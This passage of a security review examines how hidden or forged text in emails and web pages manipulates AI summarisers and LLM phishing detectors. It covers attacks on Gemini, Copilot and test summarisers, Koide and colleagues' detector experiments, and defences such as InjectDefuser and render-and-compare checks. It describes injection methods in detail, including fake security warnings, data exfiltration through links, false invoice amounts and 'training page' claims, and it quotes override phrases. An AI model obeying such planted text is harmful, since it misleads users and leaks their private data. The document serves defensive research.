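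SpamAssassin works mainly by fixed rules, whereas Barracuda and Microsoft are most concerned about filters that use machine learning. For future work, Dalmiere and colleagues suggest testing commercial machine-learning filters and measuring how many emails reach the inbox.

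## Email summaries altered by text the reader cannot see

Phishers hide filler text in emails to get them past filters. Hidden text can also do harm after delivery, when the recipient asks an AI assistant to summarise the email.

Suppose a choir secretary's email reads "Rehearsal is on Tuesday at seven", and someone has added a line in font size zero instructing any AI assistant to end its summary with "Bring £5 for the piano fund". A member who opens the email sees only the rehearsal time, but one who clicks a summarise button may also read that everyone should bring £5. The request looks like part of the summary, and nothing on the screen shows where it came from.

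People use summaries to avoid reading their emails, so many would never notice that the email's visible text doesn't mention money. The attack may work even if they never open the email. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes someone who ignores a suspicious message, then asks for a summary of the whole inbox and finds the same message on the to-do list as an urgent recommendation.

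### A false security warning in Gemini

In July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, published *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), which demonstrates an attack on Gemini for Workspace, the assistant in Gmail and Google's office programs. The attack used an ordinary-looking email with an instruction hidden by styling. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call. The warning looked as if it came from Google.

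Because the warning gave a phone number, the email needed no link or attachment that a filter could check. A text-only filter receives the whole instruction, including the fake warning, and could flag the email for its wording. Figueroa says spam filters check only harmless prose, but this is true only of filters that discard hidden text.

The hidden instruction was inside a tag that made it look like a message from an administrator, and Figueroa thinks Gemini gave it higher priority for that reason. This is plausible, but the post doesn't compare the email with one that lacks the tag or report how often the attack worked. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had already published protections, so the demonstration at least shows that those protections were incomplete.

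0DIN rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk but each recipient would have to ask for a summary and act on it. Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of this attack in real use, according to TechBriefly (2025). On its help page about Workspace protections, Google warns that users can accidentally bring malicious content into a prompt by referring to something an attacker has shared with them. The demonstration predates any changes Google made in response, so it is weak evidence of how Gemini behaves now.

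### Dozens of hidden copies

The Gemini warning appeared at the end of an otherwise normal summary. In August 2025 the security company CloudSEK tried to replace the whole summary. It tested the method on a web page but expects it to work in emails too. The visible paragraphs discussed nerve signals and the immune system. The hidden text contained dozens of copies of steps for running a command in Windows, plus repeated instructions to output only those steps and ignore everything else. CloudSEK calls the repetition "prompt overdose".

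CloudSEK gave the page to Sider.ai, a commercial summariser, and to a browser extension it had built. Most of the summaries contained only the planted steps, but CloudSEK gives no counts. Some also described the visible paragraphs, which might well make a reader suspicious, because a remark about immune feedback loops would follow a set of computer instructions. CloudSEK speculates that better wording could bring the success rate close to 100%.

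According to CloudSEK, the copies overwhelm the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and displace the legitimate content. But the mixed summaries cover the visible text, so that text must still have fitted in the window. Repetition may have drawn the model's attention to the steps, or the directive may have been enough on its own. CloudSEK doesn't report a test with a single copy, and the experiments with PDFs gave conflicting results on whether repetition helps.

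The planted steps imitated a ClickFix scam but used a harmless command for the test. Unlike the command on LayerX's BioShock page, a command in a summary is ordinary text that the user can copy and paste. The assistant also gives the instructions itself, whereas LayerX's assistants only approved instructions the visitor had already found.

### Copilot in Outlook and in Teams

Gemini's false warning could deceive a user, but it didn't take any data. The security company Permiso found a potentially more serious risk in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can also search a user's Teams chats, files and meeting notes. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published on 12 March 2026, compares three places where a user can ask for a summary: the Summarize button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams.

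Copilot refused to summarise a short email that blatantly told it to add the words "I AM GROOT". Longer, more natural emails gave mixed results. The Summarize button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused, but in some email programs it complied. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's words added. Permiso doesn't give success rates for any of the three.

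Permiso points out that users think of Copilot as one product and will use whichever version answers them. Someone who gets a refusal in Outlook could assume it is a glitch and try again in Teams, where the attack was more likely to work.

The researchers then used planted text to add an "Action Required" section to the summary, with a link and a warning about an unfamiliar sign-in. They also got Copilot to look up recent Teams messages and put some information from them into the link. A web address can carry extra text, which the site's owner receives when someone opens the link. A user who clicked it to secure their account could send part of a private conversation to the attacker.

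Permiso says this doesn't guarantee data theft. The outcome depends on what Copilot can retrieve, how the program displays the link, and which other protections the organisation uses. Permiso describes the planted text as appended to the email and explains that an attacker could hide it with styling, but doesn't give separate results for hidden text.

*Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti, who discovered the flaw, thought the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the message became inside the assistant's interface. The effect seems likely, since people have had years of warnings about emails and few about summaries. But Permiso reports no test with users, so the size of the effect is as uncertain as it was for LayerX's page.

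Microsoft treated this as a security vulnerability and not just a content issue, probably because of the link to private data. It listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-26133, under information disclosure. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a severity of 7.1 out of 10, no known exploitation and an official fix. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) includes a 16 March assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also records no exploitation.

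Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished rolling out the fix to all affected versions on 11 March. Permiso's report, published the next day, doesn't mention a retest. Microsoft had traced part of the problem to how some programs displayed content and handled links, so it may have made the links safer without fully preventing Copilot from repeating planted text. In that case, a false warning with a phone number, like the one in Gemini, might still appear in a summary.

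### Ten clean runs and ten altered ones

None of these three demonstrations included success counts, but the security company Forcepoint published some in August 2026 from a small experiment with a summariser it had built for the purpose. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, explains that an Outlook add-in sent each email to a script, which merged the headers and body into one prompt and passed it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model's only standing instructions were that it was an email summariser and should summarise the email the user provided.

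This summariser had none of the usual safeguards. It didn't remove hidden text, separate the headers from the body, or warn the model that the email might be untrustworthy. Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system and stresses that the attack isn't against Outlook, the model or any named product.

The altered email had 537 visible characters and 472 hidden ones. The hidden text described the visible message as an outdated draft, gave a different date and invoice amount, and told the model not to mention the change. In Outlook, the only visible difference from the clean email was extra space before the sign-off.

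Forcepoint chose four outcomes to measure before running the test, so it could not pick the best-looking ones afterwards. It then summarised each email ten times.

| Outcome chosen in advance | Clean email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary gives the false amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Summary gives the false date and time, 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
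| Summary names Diego Siciliani | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Summary gives the deadline of 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one, but the hidden text didn't change any bank details, so someone who paid the amount in the summary would overpay the real supplier. To profit, an attacker would also have to be the supplier or redirect the payment.

The altered summaries left out the true details, which made the deception harder to notice. If a summary had listed two amounts, a careful reader would probably have opened the email to check. None of the altered summaries mentioned the hidden notice or a superseded draft. They also appeared slightly faster than the clean ones, probably because they were shorter.

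The ten runs behind the score of 10 out of 10 amount to little more than one test of one email, because Forcepoint set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to 0. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer each time. The runs show that the result is repeatable, but not how often the attack would work with other emails, other models or a higher temperature.

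Khodayari and colleagues got a much lower success rate with injections from real web pages. Forcepoint had the advantage of tailoring its hidden text to one email and one task. An attacker who sends the email has the same advantage, so the success rate from web pages may be too low for emails like this one.

### A forged reply with nothing hidden

The August email combined invisible text with an instruction to the model, so it couldn't show whether both were necessary. Forcepoint tested them separately in a follow-up on 28 September. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes three ways of presenting the false text: in plain view, after 30 blank lines, and hidden with styling. Forcepoint made two versions of each, one with an explicit instruction to the AI and one without, and ran each of the six emails ten times.

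The false amount and date appeared in all 60 summaries, according to セキュリティ対策Lab's *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (2026), an article from a Japanese security news site. They appeared even in the ten summaries of the email that had no hidden text and no instruction.

The false text looked like a second email in the same thread, with its own sender, recipient, date and subject. It gave the unpaid invoice as €46,200 instead of €8,650. The model seems to have treated this message as the newer one, which would be reasonable in a real thread, where people often correct earlier figures. Email replies normally quote other messages, so a forged one doesn't look out of place in the body. A detector that searches for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would not flag it.

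The explicit instruction mattered more for the true details. In all three versions that had it, the summary left out all four correct facts that Forcepoint was checking for. Without the instruction, the 30 blank lines were enough to remove half of the correct information.

In this test, the false text could change the summary without being hidden. Hiding it mainly helps an attacker by keeping the recipient from noticing it in the email. A recipient who opened the plain-view version could read both amounts, while the blank lines pushed the false message down the page, where a person might not scroll. The follow-up again used one mail program, a temperature of 0 and no safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how a commercial product would perform.

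### Hidden instructions in real phishing emails

Attackers have also sent emails containing instructions for AI assistants. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in July 2025, the same month as the Gemini demonstration. In October 2026, the company described a campaign that used the same message to target both the recipient and the assistant.

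*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Barracuda's sample, a phishing email that looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that rely on reputation. The message included a password-protected attachment and its password, so the recipient could open a file that many security tools can't inspect. It also contained a hidden instruction that could make an AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent.

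Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a priority action to change a supplier's payment details. This would solve the attacker's problem in Forcepoint's experiment, because the money would go to a new account. Another example was a CV with a hidden request for an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10.

These emails are good evidence that some attackers now write for AI assistants, but much weaker evidence that the method works. Neither account of Barracuda's research describes an assistant that followed the instructions or a victim who lost money. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Bertiger and Wescott seldom saw explicit commands to AI models, so such emails may still be rare.

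The effect would also vary between products. Barracuda lists four common hiding methods, and Arntz notes that hidden content reaches the model only if the tool keeps it when preparing the email. Many tools discard HTML comments when they strip the markup, but keep text hidden with CSS. Base64-encoded text may reach the model but have no effect unless the model decodes it. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant the recipient uses can't be sure that any given method will work.

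### Which safeguards would help

Figueroa, CloudSEK, Gibney and Barracuda recommend removing hidden text before the model receives the email. This would have stopped the Gemini demonstration and Forcepoint's August test if the tool recognised the hiding method. But Apollo Raines, a developer whom Arntz quotes, calls it an arms race in which "each new encoding trick is a new hole". Removing hidden text also doesn't prevent attacks that use a visible forged reply.

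Figueroa and CloudSEK both suggest treating white text as suspicious, but white text is readable on a dark button, so the tool has to check the background too. Gibney's first recommendation is to extract only the text that the user can see, which avoids the need for long lists of suspicious styles. That tool would still extract a forged message placed below 30 blank lines, because the recipient could scroll down to it.

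Removing hidden text before summarising an email does less harm than blocking the email for containing it. Many marketing emails contain a hidden preheader, and a summary loses little by leaving it out. Figueroa also suggests automatically quarantining emails that contain hidden elements with white or zero-width text, but this would probably hold back many ordinary newsletters.

Figueroa also suggests that developers tell the model to ignore anything invisible, which it can do only if it receives the styling. Gibney recommends marking the whole email as untrusted and keeping the headers separate from the body. Neither step requires the styling. CloudSEK suggests giving repeated text less weight, but the attack in Forcepoint's test worked with only one copy of the hidden text.

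Other safeguards check the summary after the model has written it. Figueroa suggests scanning it for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This might catch the false warnings in Gemini and Copilot, but a false invoice amount would not stand out. Gibney suggests comparing the summary with the source. This works only if the comparison uses the email as the reader sees it, because the stored text also contains the false amount.

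Forcepoint didn't test any of these safeguards, and Gibney leaves them for later work. Companies that buy an assistant often can't change how it prepares emails, but they can limit what it may do without permission. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details. Whoever approves a payment needs to check the amount and account against the original invoice or the supplier's records, since the false figure may be visible only in the summary.

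## Phishing-site detectors that also look at screenshots

Forcepoint's summariser read only the stored text of each email, so it couldn't tell what the recipient saw. An obvious remedy is to give the model a screenshot as well, as some phishing-site detectors already do. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba found that text planted on a phishing site could still make such a detector fail with each of the four models they tried.

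Screenshots help detect phishing because a fake login page has to look like the real one to fool visitors. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) asked models which company each of 19,131 real phishing sites imitated. Given screenshots, the two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, named the right company 93% to 95% of the time. Adding the HTML or the web address didn't reliably improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, because the added text could mislead the model. Ji and Kim recommend using the screenshot as the main input and HTML as a supplement. They didn't test sites with instructions planted to manipulate the model.

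### Three inputs that the attacker controls

Koide and colleagues tested a detector that gives a multimodal model a page's web address, HTML and screenshot. The screenshot reveals some of the differences between the page's code and what a visitor sees, such as those created by misleading fonts, which text-only tools miss. But the attacker builds the whole site, and so can put a message to the model in any of the three inputs.

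Suppose a fake choir website uses an image to ask visitors for their email password, while a hidden HTML comment describes the page as a typing exercise. A text-only tool reads the comment but not the request, and a screenshot-based tool reads only the request. The detector with three inputs receives both and has to weigh the conflicting evidence.

Koide and colleagues use the term "perceptual asymmetry" for text that a model processes but a person doesn't notice. This is broader than a rendering gap because it includes visible text that hardly anyone reads, such as small, pale print or the end of a long web address. The attacker needs the message to be inconspicuous because an obvious note to an AI system might scare off victims. The researchers didn't test how noticeable their messages were to real users.

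### Two thousand fake login pages

The main test used imitation login pages for ten brands that phishers often copy, including Microsoft, Amazon and Spotify. The researchers wrote 25 messages and put each one in eight places on each brand's page, one place at a time, for a total of 2,000 pages. Five of the places, such as comments and metadata, don't appear in a screenshot. The other three hold faint or tiny text that the browser draws.

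| Type of message | What it tries to do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of legitimacy | Make the page seem harmless | 5 |
| Change of role | Give the model a different persona or weaker standards | 8 |
| Safety trigger | Make the model or a content filter refuse to answer | 4 |
| Format change | Produce an answer that the detector's software can't use | 5 |
| Flooding | Use up time or tokens | 3 |

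Every page was a phishing page with a random string of letters as its web address, which should have made it easy to recognise. Without a planted message, each model answered correctly in all 50 trials with each prompt.

An attack counted as successful if the detector returned anything except a valid "true" for phishing, including a refusal or a malformed answer. This makes sense for an automated system, because software that needs "true" or "false" may not be able to act on "probably". In several cases, the model's explanation mentioned signs of phishing even though its answer was unusable.

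A more cautious system could block or hold any page for which the detector gives no valid answer. This could stop many of these attacks, since 12 of the 25 messages were meant to disrupt the detector rather than persuade it. The overall success rates don't separate wrong verdicts from broken answers.

| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
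| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The simple prompt contained only the question of whether the site was phishing. The detailed prompt, based on the researchers' earlier detector, listed what the model should look for in the domain, the page's appearance and the HTML. It improved GPT-5's results a lot but made Grok 4 Fast's worse. InjectDefuser is the researchers' own defence.

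### Why false claims worked better than commands

False claims of legitimacy were the most effective type of message. With the simple prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of pages for GPT-5 and 97.3% for Grok 4 Fast.

Like the false statements planted in PDFs, these claims contain no instructions for a defence to find. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes this reliance on finding instructions as a general weakness of current defences. But such claims don't always work. The same paper cites a test in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

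The difference may arise because a code reviewer can check the code itself, while little on a web page proves or disproves that it is a training exercise. The claim is plausible because companies do train their staff with fake phishing pages, and the dummy links on the imitation pages may have made it more believable. Still, there is little reason to design a detector to accept the claim, because flagging a training page does much less harm than approving a real phishing page.

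### The cost of better vision

Messages in text that people never see generally succeeded more often than messages drawn on the page. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because models learn to follow instructions mainly from written examples, while the images in their training are mostly there to be described. When the researchers gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image, the models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the text.

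Faint text on the page still worked against models with good enough vision to read it, but those with weak vision seemed to miss it. Koide and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because better vision may help a model recognise phishing but also lets it read text that people overlook.

The main test is fairly weak evidence for this trade-off. The models received both the screenshot and the HTML, where text that is nearly invisible on the screen can appear as ordinary text, so they may have read the message there. The researchers also never ran the detector without the screenshot, so their results can't show whether adding it made the detector safer or easier to fool overall.

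A smaller test better isolates the effect of the screenshot. It covered two steps that existing detectors carry out from a screenshot, which are deciding whether a page asks for login details and naming the brand. The researchers put faint messages on 40 pages. GPT-5, which resisted best in the main test, failed on 8 pages in the first task and 5 in the second. Gemma 3, the lightest model, failed on one page in each. These results fit the trade-off, but Llama 4 failed on 10 pages in one task and only 1 in the other, so a model's ability to see the messages can't be the whole explanation.

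A screenshot helps against content that an attacker hides from the tool, but it also gives the attacker another way to reach the model. Text hidden in the HTML still reaches the model too, and that was generally the stronger route. A developer could block it by giving the model only the screenshot. Ji and Kim's results suggest that the model would still identify brands well, but it would lose useful evidence, such as where a login form sends the password.

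### How InjectDefuser works

The first of InjectDefuser's three parts is a prompt that marks where the untrusted content begins and ends. If a detector always put "END OF PAGE" after the HTML, an attacker could write those words in the page, and the model might treat the text after them as the developer's instructions. InjectDefuser's markers contain an unpredictable identifier, so an attacker can't copy them in advance. The prompt tells the model to treat everything between the markers as evidence about the page and never as instructions. It also splits the web address into its parts, which makes a false domain easier to spot.

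The second part is a list of genuine domains for known brands. Software looks for a brand name in the page's title and metadata, finds that brand's real domains, and gives them to the model for comparison. Koide and colleagues treat this part as optional, since someone has to keep the list complete and up to date. The attacker also writes the title and metadata, and could leave the brand out. It would be harder to hide the brand from software that looked for it in the screenshot, because victims have to see it too. However, some of the faint messages in the smaller test made models name an organisation that didn't exist.

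The third part checks the format of the answer. It repairs small errors and treats serious ones as a possible sign of manipulation. This helps against messages that try to break the detector's output, but a false verdict in the correct format passes the check.

With GPT-5, the detector averaged 14.65 seconds per site, including about 3 seconds for the defence's processing. The defence also added at least 573 tokens, which cost about $0.0007. The researchers report results only for the three parts together, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

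The prompt also warns the model about claims that a page is for education, research or a demonstration. The test messages made the same kinds of claim, so the defence might do worse against an excuse the researchers hadn't thought of.

InjectDefuser sometimes did worse than the detailed prompt. In 200 tests where the messages were only in the web address, attacks on Grok 4 Fast succeeded 33.5% of the time with the simple prompt, 2% with the detailed prompt and 8% with InjectDefuser.

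### Real phishing sites and false alarms

Koide and colleagues also planted messages in copies of 25 real phishing sites. They put each of three types of message in each of three kinds of place, which gave 225 pages. They measured false positives on 250 legitimate but little-known websites with no planted messages.

| Model | Attack success, simple prompt | Attack success, InjectDefuser | False positives, simple prompt | False positives, InjectDefuser |
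|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

InjectDefuser helped every model here too, but GPT-5 did much worse with it than in the main test, failing on 20 of these 225 pages compared with 5 of the 2,000 imitation pages. Real pages are longer and messier, which may make a planted message harder to separate from the rest. The different mix of messages probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5 with the defence resisted nearly every message on the imitation pages. The researchers tested only sites that every model had recognised as phishing before they added the messages, so less obvious sites could be easier to disguise.

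InjectDefuser lowered the attack success rate against Gemma 3, but Gemma 3 also flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites as phishing. Some of the improvement may come from labelling more pages as phishing regardless of their content, since a detector that flagged every page would have an attack success rate of zero. Out of 10,000 similar legitimate pages, Gemma 3 with InjectDefuser would wrongly flag about 2,500, and GPT-5 with InjectDefuser about 120. The defence seems practical only with a strong model, as the researchers acknowledge.

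### Tests on newer models

All four models date from 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the phishing test with newer ones. Studies of other tasks suggest that the best newer models resist fixed commands well, but that models still differ widely. In Zhang and colleagues' document test, GPT-5.5 followed none of the planted commands, whether they appeared as text or as images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 98.2% of those planted as text and 55.4% of those planted as images.

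Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted commands in documents used for question answering. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed at most about 5% of the commands of each type when they appeared as text, and none when they appeared in page images. Three models that the researchers examined more closely could often copy out and identify a command in an image without following it, so a model that reads images better won't necessarily follow more of the commands in them. This finding is less reassuring for phishing detectors, because a false claim of legitimacy can work if the model simply reads it and treats it as true.

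Larger type and higher image resolution each raised the success rate of one kind of command by more than 25 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model. Lower resolution would weaken some attacks, but the model also answered ordinary questions less accurately from the lowest-resolution images.

The protection that images offer may not last. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Training models to operate computers from screenshots could unintentionally have the same effect.

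Koide and colleagues used fixed messages, but a real attacker could revise a message until it worked. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much revision helps against AI agents that carry out tasks on web pages. The original injections, mostly from real websites, succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts with revisions, the rate was 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% for the other five models. A phisher would usually get less feedback than in these tests, since a detector may reveal only whether it blocked the site.

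The same study asked models to spot the injections. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, but it flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess 25% to 30% of the pages, including some harmless ones. Under Koide and colleagues' scoring, a refusal on a phishing page would count as a successful attack. Spotting an injection didn't ensure that a model would ignore it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in a separate test.

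### Words that people can read and models can't

A screenshot can also contain text that the visitor reads and the model misses. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested images with two layers of text, one in the outlines and one in the shading. People read the shaded layer correctly 96.3% of the time, while none of the six models exceeded 1%. Shrinking the image made the shaded text readable to the models but hid the outlined text from everyone.

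*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) reports this kind of text in real content moderation, where people could read web domains and contact details in images in which the reviewing model detected no text. Shrinking or blurring the images recovered only some of the text. Phishing pages could probably exploit the same weakness, though neither study tested a phishing page.

### Signs of real use

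Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites and found no clear examples of text aimed at AI detectors. Related cases have since appeared. In March 2026, Unit 42 described a web page with instructions for an AI system that reviews advertisements, the first such case it had seen. The padded phishing attachment that Kopriva found in July resembles the flooding messages, if it was meant to exhaust an AI scanner.

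*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes the closest case, a phishing email campaign. Below the visible lure and a long blank space, the emails had small grey text that imitated an AI assistant's background information. The text seems to have been meant to distract a scanner from the lure. Scholten and Filar, who work for Sublime Security, say the company's AI analyst flagged the emails as malicious. They don't report whether the text fooled any other scanner.

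## Checking the source text against the rendered view

Koide and colleagues' phishing detector gave a model both a page's code and a screenshot, and relied on the model to notice any conflict. A render-and-compare check uses an ordinary program instead. It renders the content, reads the image with OCR, and measures how much the result differs from the source text. Because the program only counts words, a message planted in the page can't persuade it. LayerX lists this check first among the recommendations it published with its BioShock test.

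### From a picture back to text

The program opens the page, email or document in an isolated browser or viewer to keep any harmful code away from the organisation's other systems. It must still load the original fonts. If it blocks them as a precaution, the browser uses a standard font, a page that stores KHOOR also displays KHOOR, and the program detects no mismatch.

Next, the program takes a screenshot of the whole page, including the parts a visitor would have to scroll to, and runs OCR on it. It puts the source text and the OCR text into the same form, for example by ignoring capitalization and removing invisible characters, and aligns them word by word.

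The alignment must account for order. "Pay Ann, not Bob" and "Pay Bob, not Ann" contain the same words, so a program that only counts words would find no difference. A check that compares sequences would detect a PDF that displays ABC but extracts as CAB, although Liu and Ming, who describe this example, say that no check based on differences would. Their claim holds for checks that ignore order. However, comparing sequences would also flag harmless reordering, and Liu and Ming's scanner found a possible ordering problem in about 3% of ordinary academic papers.

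Wermelinger lists a variant that removes any content with no visual impact. A program can draw the page with and without a piece of text, and if the two pictures are identical, nobody could have seen that text. This avoids OCR errors, but it finds only hidden text. A word in a misleading font would pass because removing it changes the picture.

### Two scores

The check needs separate scores for the share of visible words missing from the source text and the share of source words missing from the rendered image. The examples in this table are invented.

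| Example | Visible words missing from the source | Source words missing from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Page with 58 of its 60 words in a letter-swapping font | 58 of 60 (97%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| 20-word email with 400 hidden filler words | 0 of 20 (0%) | 400 of 420 (95%) |
| 12-word email with a QR code made of table cells | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |

A program that calculated only the first score would miss the padded email. Neither score would reveal the QR code, because its web address isn't made of words in either version. OCR might misread some of the squares as letters, which would put the scores slightly above zero. The program has to run a QR decoder on the same picture and check the address separately.

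Percentages also miss small changes. If an agreement like Tritium's, with "Delaware" stored in place of "Maryland", had 3,000 words, the one changed word would score 0.03% in each direction, far below the usual OCR error rate. The scores can detect a hidden story or a scrambled page, but detecting a changed name or amount requires a closer check of the part of the page where it appears.

### PhantomLint

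*PhantomLint* describes a working tool that uses this check to find hidden AI instructions in PDFs and web pages. A small language model compares each block of text with ten phrases typical of hidden instructions, such as "give a positive review". If a passage in the block resembles one of them, the tool renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block, runs OCR on it, and lists the stored words that are missing from the OCR output. It raises an alarm only if those words overlap with the suspicious passage.

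The small area matters because the same words may be visible elsewhere on the page. For example, a paper about prompt injection might visibly quote "ignore all previous instructions" on the same page as a hidden copy.

OCR can also read text that people can't. The tool's OCR program recognised almost-white text on a white background, which would have led the tool to treat hidden text as visible. The tool therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

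It found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents made for the test, which covered nine ways of hiding text. It also found at least part of the instruction in all 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and research papers, and raised no alarm on six documents whose prompts were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, it flagged three. All three were false alarms caused by OCR errors, two with non-English letters and one with very small print.

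The 113 successes show that the tool finds common hidden prompts, but they are weak evidence that it finds unusual ones. Many of the documents came from Google searches for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "well qualified candidate", and the tool's list contains nearly the same phrases.

The list of phrases also helps explain the low rate of false alarms, since the tool ignores any mismatch in text that doesn't resemble a prompt, so it would ignore the hidden stories in salted emails and a false invoice amount. On LayerX's BioShock page, it would have no reason to examine the fan fiction, and it doesn't look for visible words that are missing from the source.

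### A spam filter that reads the rendered email

*VBSF* (Hossary and Tomasin, 2025) classifies the rendered email without comparing it with the source. The filter renders each email as an image. OCR extracts the visible words for two text classifiers, while a neural network classifies the email by its appearance. A final classifier combines the three outputs. Hidden filler that doesn't appear in the image has no effect on the result.

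The filter's accuracy was 98.3%, with a reported false positive rate of 1.2% and a false negative rate of 0.5%. These figures add up to 100%, so the two error rates must be shares of all the test emails, whereas a false positive rate is normally the share of legitimate emails that a filter wrongly flags. The dataset had 4,009 legitimate emails and 3,800 spam emails. If the test portion had the same mix, the filter wrongly flagged about 2.3% of legitimate emails and missed about 1% of spam.

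Rendering the emails helped less than the overall accuracy suggests. Hossary and Tomasin ran six kinds of text classifier on the original HTML and on the OCR text. One classifier's accuracy rose from 80% on the HTML to 96% on the OCR text, but the others gained two percentage points or less. The best classifier scored 96% on the HTML and 97% on the OCR text.

The data may explain the small gains. Most of the emails came from two public collections from the early 2000s, and the researchers added hiding tricks to only a few of them. A test on recent emails that use these tricks could show a much larger benefit. Hossary and Tomasin do not report a running time.

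A filter of this kind also leaves hidden text in the emails it delivers, where a text-only assistant can still read it. The assistant could read the OCR text instead, but that text isn't automatically safe. Liu and colleagues found that a model carried out planted commands 71% of the time when it received a document's original text, 42% when it received an OCR transcript, and 1% when it received the page images. OCR removes what people can't see, but a command in plain view becomes ordinary text again. (Giving the model the image has its own risks, as the phishing-detector tests showed.)

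### Cheaper checks

Rendering every page and reading the text from the image takes a lot of computing, so LayerX also recommends checks that skip this step. A tool can search the styling for signs of hidden text, such as text the same colour as its background, near-zero opacity, type smaller than 5 pixels, positions off the screen, and a large share of hidden content. The share of hidden content is probably the most useful sign for email, because even an ordinary newsletter hides a line of preview text, but a salted email hides most of its words.

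These signs don't reveal a misleading font, so LayerX also suggests retrieving the font file and looking for abnormal pairings in its character map. Checking what the glyphs look like still requires drawing them.

Tritium published a simple version of this font check. It uses the font to draw an 80-character test string consisting of a sentence that contains every letter, the same sentence in capitals, and the ten digits. It runs OCR on the image and counts the single-character changes needed to turn the result back into the original. A font that swaps the capitals M and D would produce two errors, for a score of 78 out of 80, or 97.5%. Tritium treats any score below 100% as suspicious, which is reasonable only because the letters are large, clean and well spaced.

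A legitimate font could fail the check if its capital I looks like a small L. Tritium reports results for only one ordinary font and one altered font, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The check also examines only ordinary letters and digits, one at a time. A font could draw all of those correctly and still display a message stored in other characters. ShieldFont might also pass, because its substitution rules apply to combinations of letters. Markwood and colleagues' method checks whichever characters a document uses, which closes the gap for other characters but not for letter combinations.

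Liu and Ming's PDF scanner looks for suspicious structures without rendering the page. In their tests, it took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering each paper and running OCR took more than 20 seconds on the same hardware. At those speeds, scanning 100,000 similar PDFs a day would take one machine about 8 hours, while rendering and OCR would require 23 machines running around the clock.

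But the scanner's font rule flagged 6.8% of the academic papers. The researchers inspected a random sample of 30 and found them all harmless, with most flagged because of the typesetting software scientists use. The same rule flagged only 0.24% of 5,000 PDFs from the web. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files to render and compare, not which to block. The font rule would require the company to render about 6,800 PDFs a day at the academic rate, but only 240 at the web rate.

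For Office files, a program can work out much of the rendered view without drawing anything. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because its number format shows values in thousands. Li's tool, Prism, applies the file format's display rules and takes about half a millisecond per document. It recovered the correct text from all 28 extra test files. When used to check another program's output, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents, but several of those five contained real differences, such as text placed outside the visible part of a slide.

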